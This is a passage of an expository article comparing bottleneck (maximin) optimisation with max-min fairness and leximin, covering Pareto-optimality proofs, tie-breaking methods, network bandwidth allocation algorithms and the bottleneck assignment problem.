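# Bottleneck optimisation versus max-min fairness: why optimising only the worst-off outcome can fail Pareto-optimality

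## The two criteria and how they relate to Pareto-optimality

Bottleneck optimisation and max-min fairness are two criteria for choosing among options that affect several people or several parts of a system. Bottleneck optimisation makes the worst outcome as good as possible and then stops. Max-min fairness does the same, then moves on to the second-worst outcome, the third-worst and so on. Network engineers use such criteria to share out capacity, economists to compare distributions of welfare, and planners to prepare for bad scenarios.

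An example with three people shows the difference. Under one option, each person gets 1 unit of some good, written (1, 1, 1). Under the other, the first person still gets 1 and the other two get 5 each, written (1, 5, 5). The smallest outcome is 1 in both cases, so the bottleneck objective scores the options equally, and a procedure that uses only that objective may return either. But (1, 1, 1) is not Pareto-optimal, because moving to (1, 5, 5) gives two people 4 more units each and leaves nobody worse off. Max-min fairness selects (1, 5, 5). Radunović and Le Boudec (2006), in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*, describe this potential waste as the main problem with judging a society or a network by its worst-off member alone.

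### Definitions

An *outcome vector* lists what each person gets under one option. The entries can also represent data flows, groups or scenarios, and larger entries are better unless they are costs. The *feasible set* contains the outcome vectors of all available options.

The *bottleneck objective*, or *maximin*, is to make the smallest outcome as large as possible, that is, to maximise min(x₁, …, xₙ) over the feasible set. If m is the maximum, any option whose smallest outcome equals m is a *bottleneck optimum*, and there are often many. In the opening example, m is 1 and both options are bottleneck optima.

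One option *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. An option is *Pareto-optimal* when no feasible option dominates it. It is *weakly Pareto-optimal* when no feasible option is strictly better for everyone, which is a much weaker condition. For example, (1, 1, 1) remains weakly Pareto-optimal even when (1, 1000, 1000) is feasible, because the first person gains nothing from the switch.

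*Leximin* compares whole vectors by sorting each from smallest to largest, then comparing the smallest entries, the second-smallest if those tie, and so on until a difference appears. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) gives the example of (1, 4, 7, 1), which sorts to (1, 1, 4, 7), keeping both 1s. Sorting discards information about who gets what, so (1, 5, 5) and (5, 1, 5) tie. A leximin optimum is a feasible vector that no other feasible vector beats in this comparison.

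An outcome vector is *max-min fair* when no entry can be raised without lowering another that is no larger than it. Suppose the only options are (1, 5, 5) and (1, 2, 9). The vector (1, 5, 5) is max-min fair because raising the third person from 5 to 9 would lower the second, who also has 5, to 2. The vector (1, 2, 9) is not, because the second person can rise from 2 to 5 and only the third, who has 9, loses. An entry is *saturated* when raising it further would push another entry below that entry's secured level. The usual algorithms freeze saturated entries and keep raising the rest.

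Radunović and Le Boudec explain that a max-min fair vector, if one exists, is the only leximin optimum. But a leximin optimum need not be max-min fair. Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski, in *Telecommunications network design and max-min optimization problem*, use "max-min fair" for any leximin optimum, as does much of the engineering literature.

When the entries are costs, delays or loads, smaller entries are better. The bottleneck objective becomes *min-max*, which means choosing an option whose largest cost is as small as possible. The cost version of leximin minimises the largest cost, then the second-largest, and so on. Negating every entry converts either problem into the other, so results about max-min carry over to min-max. Kasperski and Zieliński (2013), in *Bottleneck combinatorial optimization problems with uncertain costs and the OWA criterion*, define the bottleneck cost of a solution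 as the cost of its most expensive element, such as the costliest link in a route or the costliest pairing in a matching of workers to jobs. *A Greedy and Distributable Approach to the Lexicographic Bottleneck Assignment Problem* (2020) compares two assignments whose costs, sorted from largest to smallest, are (5, 3, 3, 3) and (5, 4, 3, 2). Both have a bottleneck of 5 and a total cost of 14. The lexicographic criterion selects (5, 3, 3, 3) because its second-largest cost is 3 rather than 4.

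Both criteria have different names in different fields. Welfare economists call the bottleneck objective maximin or Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, and in bargaining theory it is the egalitarian rule. In multicriteria optimisation, the study of problems with several objectives, it belongs to the family of Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) methods, which minimise the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point. The criterion that continues past the worst outcome is called "lexicographic max-min" or "lexicographic bottleneck", among other names. *Lexicographic Minimax Load Balancing for T-Adaptive Segment Routing* (2026), a paper on network routing, uses the term "lexicographic minimax", and the bottleneck problem, which concerns the most heavily used link, is only the first component of its objective. Ogryczak and colleagues trace the same idea to game theory, where it is the nucleolus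 of a matrix game, and to early work on Chebyshev approximation.

"Leximax" has different meanings in different papers. In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) use it for the order that most authors call leximin. Radunović and Le Boudec use it for the version of that order that applies to costs.

### What optimising the minimum does and does not guarantee

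If one person's outcome rises and nobody else's changes, the sum of outcomes always rises, but the minimum rises only if that person was the only one with the worst outcome. *Equity, Fairness and Multicriteria Optimization* explains that the sum is strictly increasing in every outcome, so maximising it always leads to a Pareto-optimal solution, whereas the minimum is only nondecreasing and may need refinement. Four general results show how much of this guarantee is lost when only the minimum is maximised. They hold for a feasible set of any shape, provided the optimum in question exists.

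*Every bottleneck optimum is weakly Pareto-optimal.* Let x be a bottleneck optimum with smallest entry m, and suppose some feasible y is strictly better for everyone. Everyone gets at least m in x, and therefore more than m in y, so the smallest entry of y is greater than m. But m is the largest feasible minimum, so no such y exists.

*Any outcome that dominates a bottleneck optimum is also a bottleneck optimum.* If y dominates x, each person gets at least as much in y as in x, and therefore at least m. The smallest entry of y cannot exceed m, so it equals m. This is the most useful of the four results in practice, because it means that the waste can be removed without leaving the worst-off with less. Protecting the first person, for example, cannot justify choosing (1, 1, 1) over (1, 5, 5), because that person gets 1 in both. The people who miss out may even be among the worst-off themselves,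 as in (1, 1, 1), where all three are tied for the least and two of them could have had 5.

*If only one outcome vector is bottleneck-optimal, it is Pareto-optimal.* By the previous result, any vector that dominated it would also be bottleneck-optimal, contradicting uniqueness. Only the vector has to be unique, so the result still holds if several plans produce it.

However, Ogryczak and colleagues point out that large practical problems usually have many optimal solutions rather than a unique one, and that standard solvers return one of them more or less at random. They regard this as a serious flaw in the bare max-min approach. They describe a planner who assigns clients to service facilities to minimise the largest distance. If one client lives far from every possible site, that client's distance determines the objective value, and the planner's decisions about the other clients have little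 effect on it. A solver can then return a correct optimum that sends some of those clients further than necessary.

*A leximin optimum is always a Pareto-optimal bottleneck optimum.* It is a bottleneck optimum because leximin compares the smallest entries first. To show that it is Pareto-optimal, suppose y dominates a leximin optimum x. For any k, at least n − k + 1 people have at least the k-th smallest entry of x. These people have at least as much in y, so the k-th smallest entry of y is no lower. The sum of y is larger than the sum of x, so y must be strictly higher at some position in the sorted lists. Leximin ranks y above x at the first such position, which is impossible because x is a leximin optimum.

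The proof that max-min fair vectors are Pareto-optimal is shorter. A dominating vector would raise an entry without lowering any other, which is impossible under the definition of max-min fairness.

### When the failure cannot occur

In some settings, a bottleneck optimum is already Pareto-optimal. The simplest is one where all feasible outcome vectors have the same sum. No vector can then dominate another, because the dominating vector would have a larger sum. A fixed stock of a resource is not enough, because the total benefit can still depend on how the resource is divided. For example, a clinic may have ten hours of a specialist's time to allocate, but if extra hours do nothing for one patient, giving them to that patient rather than to others who would benefit lowers the total.

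When all outcomes have the same total, none can Pareto-dominate another, but the two criteria can still disagree. For example, (1, 1, 4) and (1, 2, 3) both add up to 6 and have a minimum of 1. The bottleneck objective ranks them equally, while leximin selects (1, 2, 3).

In the other setting, surplus can be transferred. Here we assume that whenever someone has more than the minimum, it is possible to take a little from them and make everyone else at least slightly better off, as with finely divisible money. Suppose someone has more than the minimum, m, at a bottleneck optimum. Transferring only part of their surplus to everyone else would leave the donor above m and raise everyone else above m. The minimum would then be higher, which is impossible at a bottleneck optimum. So the only bottleneck optimum gives everyone exactly m, and because it is unique, it is Pareto-optimal.

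When a budget b is divided among n services and outcomes are measured in money, the max-min solution gives each service b/n. Ogryczak and colleagues also prove, without relying on transfers, that if the feasible set contains a perfectly equal vector that nothing dominates, that vector is the unique bottleneck optimum. This is because any vector with at least as high a minimum gives everyone at least the equal share, so it either coincides with the equal vector or dominates it.

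Bargaining theorists call feasible sets on which surplus can be passed down *strictly comprehensive*. On such a set, whenever one feasible vector dominates another, some feasible vector improves on the lesser one for everybody. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states that the egalitarian rule, which gives all parties the largest equal gain available, is Pareto-optimal on strictly comprehensive problems but only weakly Pareto-optimal on the wider class that bargaining theory normally studies. In a two-party diagram, the rule can fail Pareto-optimality where the outer boundary runs parallel to an axis, because one party can keep gaining there while the other's gain stays fixed.

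Those flat stretches are common outside the theory of money transfers. Spare capacity on one network link doesn't help a flow that uses a different link, and an indivisible item can't be split to give someone else a share. The opening example also has this form if the first person's outcome is capped at 1 for reasons unrelated to the other two people.

### Three ways of breaking the tie

Where ties can occur, three common repairs are to choose the bottleneck optimum with the largest sum, add a small multiple of the sum to the objective, or apply leximin. The table adds two options to the opening pair, and each repair selects a different option.

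| Option | Smallest outcome | Sum | Smallest + 0.001 × sum | Which repair selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1.003 | none |
| (1, 5, 5) | 1 | 11 | 1.011 | leximin |
| (1, 2, 9) | 1 | 12 | 1.012 | largest sum among bottleneck optima |
| (0.9, 100, 100) | 0.9 | 200.9 | 1.1009 | small weight (0.001) on the sum |

Maximising the sum among bottleneck optima means first finding m, then maximising the sum subject to nobody falling below m. The result is Pareto-optimal, because anything that dominated it would also be a bottleneck optimum and would have a larger sum. With (1, 5, 5) and (1, 2, 9) on offer, this method selects (1, 2, 9), whose total is 12 against 11. The second person does better under (1, 5, 5) and the third under (1, 2, 9), so neither vector dominates the other. Both are therefore Pareto-optimal bottleneck optima, but only (1, 5, 5) is a leximin optimum. Objecting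 to bottleneck optimisation purely because it can be wasteful is therefore not enough reason to adopt leximin. Preferring (1, 5, 5) also requires judging that 3 more units for a person who has 2 count for more than 4 more units for a person who has 5, which Pareto-optimality does not imply. Ogryczak and colleagues describe the two-step method, with the mean in place of the sum, as a very rough approximation to leximin, since it takes account of only the worst outcome and the average.

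A one-step method is to maximise min(x₁, …, xₙ) + ρ(x₁ + … + xₙ), where ρ is a small positive weight. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) credits this method, known as the augmented Tchebycheff method, to Steuer and Choo in 1983. The combined objective is strictly increasing in every entry, so its optimum is Pareto-optimal for any positive ρ. However, if ρ is too large, the optimum can have a lower minimum than necessary. In the table, even a weight of 0.001 selects (0.9, 100, 100), which leaves the worst-off person with less than they could have had. The weight has to fall below about 0.00053 before (1, 2, 9) scores higher.

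*Divide and Conquer* (2024), on reinforcement learning with several objectives, describes the same trade-off. The plain minimum gives (1, 2) and (1, 1) the same score. Adding the sum of the objectives with a positive weight ranks (1, 2) higher, but the optimum may then lie outside the region of outcomes the search was meant to target.

If the combined objective selects y when a bottleneck optimum x was available, then the smallest entry of y plus ρ times the sum of y's entries is at least m plus ρ times the sum of x's entries. The worst-off outcome can therefore lose at most ρ times the difference between the two sums. Rescaling the outcomes to a fixed range limits that difference. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) normalises all criteria to run from 0 to 1, sets ρ to 0.001, and treats the extra term mainly as a regulariser and tie-breaker.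 With two criteria whose importance weights add up to 1, as in that formulation, the largest weighted deviation can be at most 0.001 worse than its best value, which is negligible for many purposes.

Whether a positive weight on the sum can be small enough that the worst-off loses nothing depends on the feasible set. Such a weight always exists when there are finitely many outcome vectors, because there are only finitely many trades between the minimum and the sum to rule out. It also exists in linear programs, where the objective and the constraints are linear. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) restates the well-known fact that optimising two linear objectives in strict order of priority has the same solutions as optimising one weighted sum, provided the weight on the leading objective is large enough. The minimum can be treated as a linear objective by writing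 it as an extra variable that no entry may fall below.

On curved sets, every positive weight ρ may move the solution away from the bottleneck optimum. Take two people whose possible outcomes are (1 − t², 2 + t) for t between 0 and 1. The bottleneck optimum is t = 0. Increasing t from 0 gives the second person t more and the first person t² less, so every positive ρ moves the solution to t = ρ/(2 + 2ρ). At ρ = 0.001 the first person loses about a quarter of a millionth of a unit, so the objection matters more in principle than in practice, at least in this example.

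Finding a good weight in advance is harder than proving that one exists. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound* says that choosing an appropriate weight is difficult in general. *Approximate solutions to the multiple-choice knapsack problem by multiobjectivization and Chebyshev scalarization* (2023) gives an explicit upper bound on the weight for a related purpose. Below this bound, varying the importance weights on the objectives yields exactly the Pareto-optimal solutions. The formula uses the differences between those solutions, which the analyst does not know before solving the problem, so the analyst has to use a more conservative bound instead.

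Leximin needs no weight and never accepts a lower minimum in exchange for gains elsewhere. Chen and Hooker note that it considers all the disadvantaged, whereas maximin ignores everyone else once the minimum is secure, but that it requires solving a sequence of optimisation problems instead of one. In general, optimising a single formula cannot replace this sequence because, as Ogryczak and colleagues observe, no single scoring function reproduces the leximin order; weighted sums of the sorted outcomes only approach it as the gaps between the weights grow without limit.

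Unlike the two repairs that rely on sums, leximin's choice between two outcomes doesn't depend on people who get the same in both. In the comparison of (1, 2, 9) with (1, 5, 5), the first person gets 1 either way. Without that person, the choice is between (2, 9) and (5, 5), and all three repairs select (5, 5) because its minimum is higher, provided the weight on the sum is small. With that person included, both sum-based repairs switch to (1, 2, 9). Ogryczak and colleagues cite a result that leximin is the only refinement of max-min free of this dependence on unaffected people. Leximin's defenders use this independence as one of the axioms in their argument for it.

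## Sharing bandwidth in a network

The links in a data network have limited capacity, and the streams of traffic that cross them, called *flows*, compete for it. Network engineers have long used max-min fairness to decide how fast each flow may send data.

Radunović and Le Boudec illustrate the problem with two senders and one receiver. Flow 1 leaves its sender on a link of capacity 7, and flow 2 leaves its sender on a link of capacity 3. Both then cross a shared link of capacity 8 to reach the receiver. If x₁ and x₂ are the two rates, the feasible set is

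0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 7, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8.

The bottleneck objective maximises the smaller rate. Flow 2 cannot exceed 3, so the smaller rate cannot either, and (3, 3) achieves it. Every bottleneck optimum therefore gives flow 2 exactly 3 and flow 1 at least 3. The shared link then has room for up to 5 units of flow 1, so the bottleneck optima are all the points from (3, 3) to (5, 3). Of these, only (5, 3) is Pareto-optimal. At (3, 3), flow 1 could use the shared link's 2 idle units without taking anything from flow 2. An operator who admits the same amount of traffic from every stream would choose (3, 3). Ogryczak and colleagues (2004) call equal admission the most common approach among operators who aim at fairness, and warn that it can leave much of the network's capacity unused.

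A second pass holds flow 2 at 3 and maximises flow 1, which gives (5, 3). Maximising total traffic alone would not have singled out this point, since every allocation from (5, 3) to (7, 1) carries 8 units.

### Water-filling and bottleneck links

*Water-filling* finds (5, 3) without a general optimisation solver. All rates start at zero and rise at the same pace. When a link fills, the flows that cross it stay at their current rates while the others keep rising. In the example, both flows rise to 3, which fills flow 2's own link. Flow 2 stays at 3, and flow 1 rises to 5, which fills the shared link.

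A computer can find the rates without simulating the gradual rise. *A Quantitative Theory of Bottleneck Structures for Data Networks* (Ros-Giralt, Amsel and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that divides each link's remaining capacity by the number of flows on it that have no rate yet. It finds the link with the smallest result and assigns that rate to those flows on the link. It then subtracts what they use on other links and repeats. In the example, the three links start with shares of 7, 3 and 8/2 = 4, so flow 2 gets 3. This leaves 5 units on the shared link for flow 1, less than the 7 on its own link, so flow 1 gets 5. If a flow needs only a limited rate, the algorithm can treat that limit as an extra link used only by that flow.

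A link is a flow's *bottleneck link* if the flow uses it, the link is full, and no other flow on it has a higher rate. If each flow follows one fixed path, an allocation is max-min fair exactly when every flow has a bottleneck link. If every flow has one, speeding up a flow means slowing another flow on its bottleneck link, and that other flow is no faster, so the allocation is max-min fair. If some flow has no bottleneck link, every full link on its path also carries a faster flow. Taking a little bandwidth from those faster flows makes room for the slower one, so the allocation is not max-min fair.

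In network theory, then, the word "bottleneck" is associated with the iterated criterion, not the bottleneck objective. The allocation (3, 3) satisfies the bottleneck objective, but flow 1 has no bottleneck link because its own link carries 3 units out of 7 and the shared link 6 out of 8. At (5, 3), the shared link becomes flow 1's bottleneck. The allocation (7, 1) is Pareto-optimal but fails the test, because flow 2's own link has spare capacity and flow 2 is the slower flow on the shared link. When some flows have higher priority, the same condition applies to each flow's rate divided by its weight, as in *Söze* (2025), a system for allocating bandwidth by weight.

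Loose wording can make the two criteria sound the same. *LEO Topology Design Under Real-World Deployment Constraints* (2026), a paper on satellite networks, describes max-min fairness as allocating bandwidth by "maximizing the minimum rate across all flows". Taken literally, that is the bottleneck objective, which (3, 3) would satisfy.

Under max-min fairness, a flow's rate can depend on links it doesn't cross. For example, if the capacity of flow 2's own link increases from 3 to 3.5, the max-min fair allocation moves from (5, 3) to (4.5, 3.5), so flow 1 slows down. Ros-Giralt and colleagues trace these effects with a graph that connects each bottleneck link to the flows it limits, and each flow to the links it crosses.

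### Flows with several paths

When a flow can use several paths at once, applying water-filling to paths instead of flows can fail to maximise the smallest total rate. In another example from Radunović and Le Boudec, every link has capacity 1. Flow 1 can use both a direct link and a detour whose last link it shares with flow 2, which has no other route. If the rates on all three paths rise together, the shared link fills when each path carries 1/2, and the direct path continues to 1. Flow 1 ends up with 1.5 in total and flow 2 with 0.5. The max-min fair allocation is (1, 1), in which flow 1 uses only the direct link.

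One remedy is to describe the feasible set in terms of total rates. Here the constraints become x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, and water-filling on them gives (1, 1). This works because max-min fairness depends only on which total rates are feasible. However, working out the constraints on total rates for a large network takes extra computation.

Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs*, instead adjust how flows compete on each link. Each flow divides a total weight of 1 among its paths, in proportion to the rates those paths achieved in the previous round. In the example, flow 2's rate rises from 2/3 to 4/5 to 6/7 and approaches 1. Namyar and colleagues prove that if the weights settle, the result satisfies a multi-path version of the bottleneck condition. The max-min fair allocation satisfies this condition, but other allocations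 can too, so this fast method is not guaranteed to find the max-min fair allocation.

### Max-min programming and the saturation test

*Max-min programming* is the more general method. It repeats three steps until it has decided every flow:

1. Find the largest T such that every undecided flow can get at least T while the decided flows keep their rates.
2. Identify the saturated flows, meaning the undecided flows that cannot get more than T in any allocation meeting those conditions.
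3. Fix the saturated flows at T.

In the two-flow example, the first round gives T = 3 and shows that flow 2 is saturated. The second round gives T = 5 and fixes flow 1.

The second step is necessary because a solver's answer alone does not show which flows are saturated. In the first round, the solver may return (3, 3), where both flows are at T. A program that fixed both would stop at a dominated allocation. A direct test takes each flow at T in turn and maximises its rate while holding the others at or above their secured levels. If the maximum is T, the flow is saturated. This test is exact but requires solving an extra problem for every flow tested.

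*A practical algorithm for balancing the max-min fairness and throughput objectives* (Danna, Mandal and Singh, 2012) describes a version for Google with a test that needs less computation. Solving a linear program also gives a dual value for each constraint, which indicates how much that constraint limits the objective. If the requirement that a flow gets at least T has a positive dual value, the flow is saturated. The dual values of these requirements add up to 1, so at least one is positive and every round fixes at least one flow. However, some saturated flows have a dual value of zero, and finding them takes further rounds in which T does not rise. When demand was twice what each network could carry, T did not rise in 96% of the rounds on one synthetic 50-node network, compared with 11% on Google's own network.

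With n flows, max-min programming needs at most n rounds. If no flow has a limited demand and the test detects every saturated flow, it also needs no more rounds than there are links, because each round fills at least one link. With limited demands, it can still need n rounds, as in an uncongested network where every flow has a different demand and the flows reach their limits one at a time. Danna and colleagues avoid most of these rounds with a binary search for the highest demand level that the network can satisfy before another link fills. This reduced the solving time from 136 to 10 seconds on one 50-node network and from 110 to 33 minutes on a 100-node network.

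Water-filling sets all undecided rates equal to T, whereas max-min programming only requires them to be at least T. The two methods agree when the feasible set has *free disposal*, meaning that each rate has a fixed lower bound and lowering any one rate towards its bound always leaves a feasible allocation. If all undecided rates can be at least T, they can then be lowered until they equal T. Radunović and Le Boudec prove that, with free disposal, the two methods give the same result at every step, provided a max-min fair vector exists. With n flows and m explicit linear constraints, water-filling takes on the order of nm operations, while max-min programming solves up to n linear programs.

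Free disposal can fail when the parties must complete a minimum amount of work between them. Suppose the two senders are servers that must together deliver at least 7 units over the same three links, and the aim is to keep their loads low. Water-filling would give the servers equal loads, but the second can carry at most 3, so equal loads deliver at most 6 and the method finds no solution. The min-max version of max-min programming minimises the larger load and gives (4, 3). This allocation is min-max fair because the first server cannot do less when the second is at its limit, and the second could do less only if the first, which already has the larger load, did more.

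Free disposal is sufficient for water-filling to work, but not necessary. Suppose both servers' links have capacity 3, the shared link has capacity 4 and the client needs only 3 units. Free disposal still fails, but water-filling finds the correct loads of 1.5 each.

### When a max-min fair allocation exists

A feasible set has at most one max-min fair vector, because any such vector is the set's only leximin optimum. Radunović and Le Boudec prove that one exists if the feasible set is non-empty, convex and compact. A set is *convex* if any weighted average of two feasible vectors is also feasible, and *compact* if it is bounded and includes its boundary. Networks whose capacity can be divided as finely as desired normally meet both conditions.

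Xia's *Some Results on Max-min Fairness for Resource Sharing* gives a short proof that a leximin optimum of a convex compact set is max-min fair. Every non-empty compact set has a leximin optimum x. If x were not max-min fair, some feasible y would raise one of its entries without lowering any other entry that is equal or smaller. Because the set is convex, moving a very small part of the way from x to y gives another feasible vector. In this vector, the chosen entry is higher, the other entries at or below its old level have not fallen, and the larger entries are still above that level. Leximin would therefore rank the new vector above x, contradicting the optimality of x. So leximin and max-min fairness select the same single vector on convex compact sets, which is why engineers can usually treat the two terms as interchangeable.

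A max-min fair allocation also exists when flows are weighted, or when each flow's benefit is measured by any continuous, increasing function of its rate, even if the resulting set of benefits is not convex. For example, if each flow's benefit is the square of its rate, the max-min fair benefits in the two-flow example are (25, 9), which correspond to the same rates, (5, 3).

Without convexity, a max-min fair vector may not exist. Radunović and Le Boudec give two examples in which the feasible set is compact and connected. The first has corners at (1, 3) and (3, 1), as in an L-shaped region where either entry can be as high as 3, but only one can exceed 1 at a time. The vector (1, 3) is not max-min fair, because moving to (3, 1) raises the first entry and lowers only the second, which was larger. The vector (3, 1) fails for the same reason, with the entries reversed. Both are leximin optima,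 since they contain the same numbers.

The second set has corners at (1, 2) and (3, 1). Both corners have a smallest entry of 1, so leximin compares their larger entries and selects (3, 1) as its single optimum. But (3, 1) is not max-min fair, because the second entry could rise from 1 to 2 by lowering only the first entry, which is larger.

On both sets, the published version of max-min programming returns (1, 1). The first round gives T = 1. Each entry is 1 at one of the two corners, so neither is guaranteed to rise further. The procedure therefore fixes both entries and stops, although both corners dominate the result. Continuing past the first round does not guarantee Pareto-optimality unless the procedure suits the feasible set. Radunović and Le Boudec advise checking that a max-min fair vector exists for the type of problem before using the method. They constructed these sets by hand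 and know of no real network that has them. If a network could alternate between (1, 3) and (3, 1), its average rates could be (2, 2), which would be max-min fair.

Xia argues that the published procedure also mishandles ties, and a small example supports this. As printed, the rule keeps an entry undecided only if that entry is above T in every remaining vector that has any entry above T. Suppose three flows have separate links with capacities 1, 5 and 5. After the first round, (1, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 5) both remain possible, so neither of the last two flows satisfies the rule. The procedure then stops, even though both flows could have 5.

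The three-step version above avoids this problem because it fixes a flow only if no allocation can raise it. This is enough on a convex set, because if several flows can each rise in some allocation, the average of those allocations raises them all. For other sets, Xia proposes a tree search that tries fixing each tied entry in turn, solves the remaining problem on each branch, and compares the final vectors by leximin. On the set with corners (1, 2) and (3, 1), the two branches end at those corners and the search selects (3, 1). However, the number of branches can grow very quickly, and problems with indivisible choices usually require other methods.

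### What fairness costs in throughput

A max-min fair network may carry less traffic than it could. Suppose two links in a row each have capacity 1. A long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow. Every unit of the long flow displaces two units of other traffic, so total throughput is highest when the long flow gets nothing. Max-min fairness gives all three flows 1/2, for a total of 1.5 instead of 2. This allocation is also the only bottleneck optimum, so the entire loss comes from maximising the smallest rate, not from the later passes.

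Operators can choose a compromise through *α-fairness*, which maximises the sum of b^(1−α)/(1−α) over all flows, where b is a flow's rate, or the sum of log b when α is 1. At α = 0, the sum is total throughput. As α grows, a gain for a slow flow counts for more relative to the same gain for a fast one. Xia proves that the solutions converge to the max-min fair vector as α tends to infinity, provided the feasible set is convex and compact. In the network with two links, the long flow gets 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)) for any positive α.

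| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum throughput) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| infinity (max-min fairness) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The throughput lost to max-min fairness varies widely between real networks. Danna and colleagues scaled up the traffic on several networks to the most that each could carry, then doubled it to create congestion. Max-min fairness gave 0.27% less total throughput than the maximum on Abilene, an American research network with 11 nodes, and 7.7% less on Google's backbone. Neither link utilisation nor average path length explained the difference.

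Danna and colleagues also object that α is hard to set, because an operator cannot tell how much a given value will reduce any particular flow's rate. Their alternative first computes the max-min fair rates, then maximises total traffic while guaranteeing every flow at least a fraction q of its fair rate. At q = 1, the second step changes nothing, because the max-min fair allocation is Pareto-optimal. At q = 0.9, no flow loses more than a tenth of its fair rate. But on one heavily loaded synthetic network, some flows then received up to 8.1 times their fair rate, and they leave open whether operators should limit gains as well as losses.

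### Computing the rates in time

Controllers of large networks typically recompute their allocations every few minutes, and traffic changes while they do so. Namyar and colleagues found that the exact method of Danna and colleagues missed five-minute deadlines for nearly half of a traffic trace. On five hours of traffic from Microsoft's Azure network, they compared a controller that needed ten minutes with one that finished in time. The delay reduced fairness by 20% to 60% and total traffic by 10% to 30%. With delays this long, an approximate allocation for current demand can be fairer than an exact one for demand that has already changed.

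Microsoft's SWAN controller (2013) serves traffic in strict priority order and applies max-min fairness within each class. To save time, it approximates the fair rates. It sets a ceiling on every flow's rate, maximises total traffic under that ceiling, fixes the rates of flows that fall short of it, and then repeats with the ceiling raised by a constant factor. If the ceiling doubles each time, every flow gets between half and twice its fair rate. When the largest request is 1,000 times the smallest, this takes about ten linear programs, however many flows there are.

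Namyar and colleagues replace this sequence with one linear program. They divide each flow's rate into bins, such as the first unit, the next unit, the next two and the next four, and give earlier bins much more weight so that the solver fills them first. This method has the same guarantee as SWAN. In a month of use on Azure, it was on average 2.4 times, and at most 5.4 times, as fast as the previous allocator, with no loss of fairness or total traffic.

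They also prove that a single program can find the exact max-min fair rates. It sorts the rates from smallest to largest and maximises their weighted sum, with weights 1, ε, ε² and so on, where ε is small enough for the given problem. But the weights soon become too small for standard computer arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 significant digits. With ε = 0.1, the twentieth-smallest rate has a weight of 10⁻¹⁹.

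*GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into many small calculations that run in parallel on a graphics processor. It starts at α = 0 and raises α in steps until the rates stop changing. On a large cloud network, it came within 5% of the max-min fair allocation in about 0.9 seconds, while the exact method took about 350 seconds. SWAN and the methods of Namyar and colleagues took 4 to 10 times as long as GATE to reach similar quality, and a simple form of water-filling reached 92% in about 2 seconds. On the small Abilene network, where there is less to run in parallel, GATE was slower than the main alternatives.

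Bothra and colleagues also scored each allocation against the traffic and link capacities when its computation finished. Demand had shifted by about 20% by the time the exact method finished, and the method's score fell by 14%. They estimate that an efficiency gain of a few per cent can save the largest operators more than $100 million a year in network costs.

GATE's 95% score is the average share of its fair rate that each flow received, with any share above 100% counted as 100%. A network in which one flow in twenty got nothing and the rest got their fair rates would also score 95%. GATE provably converges to the max-min fair rates if it runs for long enough, but the score does not show how far any single flow was below its fair rate when the computation stopped. A limit on each flow's loss, like the one SWAN provides, is more informative for an objective meant to protect the slowest flows.

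### Systems that stop after one pass

According to Bothra and colleagues, max-min fairness is the most commonly deployed objective in production networks, but some systems instead minimise *maximum link utilisation*, the share of capacity in use on the fullest link. This is a bottleneck objective in which links take the place of people and the fullest link is the worst off. *A Fast Solver-Free Algorithm for Traffic Engineering* (2025) reports a method that, on a network topology from Meta, achieved a normalised maximum link utilisation 60% lower than that of an earlier system, POP, and ran 12 times as fast. Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering*, distribute the computation among the network's switches so that it can restart as soon as demand changes. Their system minimises maximum link utilisation or maximises total flow, and they leave fairness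 to future work.

The small example that introduces the idea ends at a Pareto-dominated solution. Flow 1 sends 4 units from node 1 to node 4, and flow 2 sends 2 units from node 2 to node 4. Traffic can enter node 4 directly from node 1 (capacity 4), directly from node 2 (capacity 2), or from node 1 through node 3 (capacity 2). Because 6 units must enter through a total capacity of 8, the fullest link must be at least 75% full, and the solutionaches that minimum. But the solution is dominated because it sends traffic between nodes 1 and 2 in both directions, with 0.25 units of flow 1 going through node 2 and 0.75 units of flow 2 going through node 1.

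Sending a quarter of a unit of each flow directly to node 4 instead would remove 0.25 units in each direction between nodes 1 and 2. The loads on the links into node 4 and the maximum utilisation would stay the same, so the objective does not favour the change. The waste is milder than at (3, 3) in the first example, because both demands are still met in full. But the extra traffic uses capacity between nodes 1 and 2 that the network might need if demand grew or another link failed.

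## Assigning tasks and indivisible supplies

A network operator can split capacity finely, but a manager usually has to give each job to one worker. In the *bottleneck assignment problem*, every pairing of a worker with a job has a value, such as a time or a distance. The aim is to give each job to a different worker so that the largest value among the chosen pairings is as small as possible. D. R. Fulkerson, Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross studied the problem at the RAND Corporation in 1953 for production lines, where the slowest worker sets the line's pace.

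The *threshold algorithm* solves the problem by deleting pairings. It removes the costliest pairing, then the next costliest, for as long as the rest still allow a complete assignment. The first pairing that it cannot remove is the bottleneck. Michael, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Intervals for Robust Bottleneck Assignment*, illustrate it with these costs:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
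|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Worker 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Worker 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The algorithm removes the 9 and the 8. Removing the 7 would leave worker 3 without a job, so the bottleneck is 7. A binary search over the costs finds the same answer with fewer checks. For 100 workers and 100 jobs, 14 checks are enough to search all 10,000 pairings.

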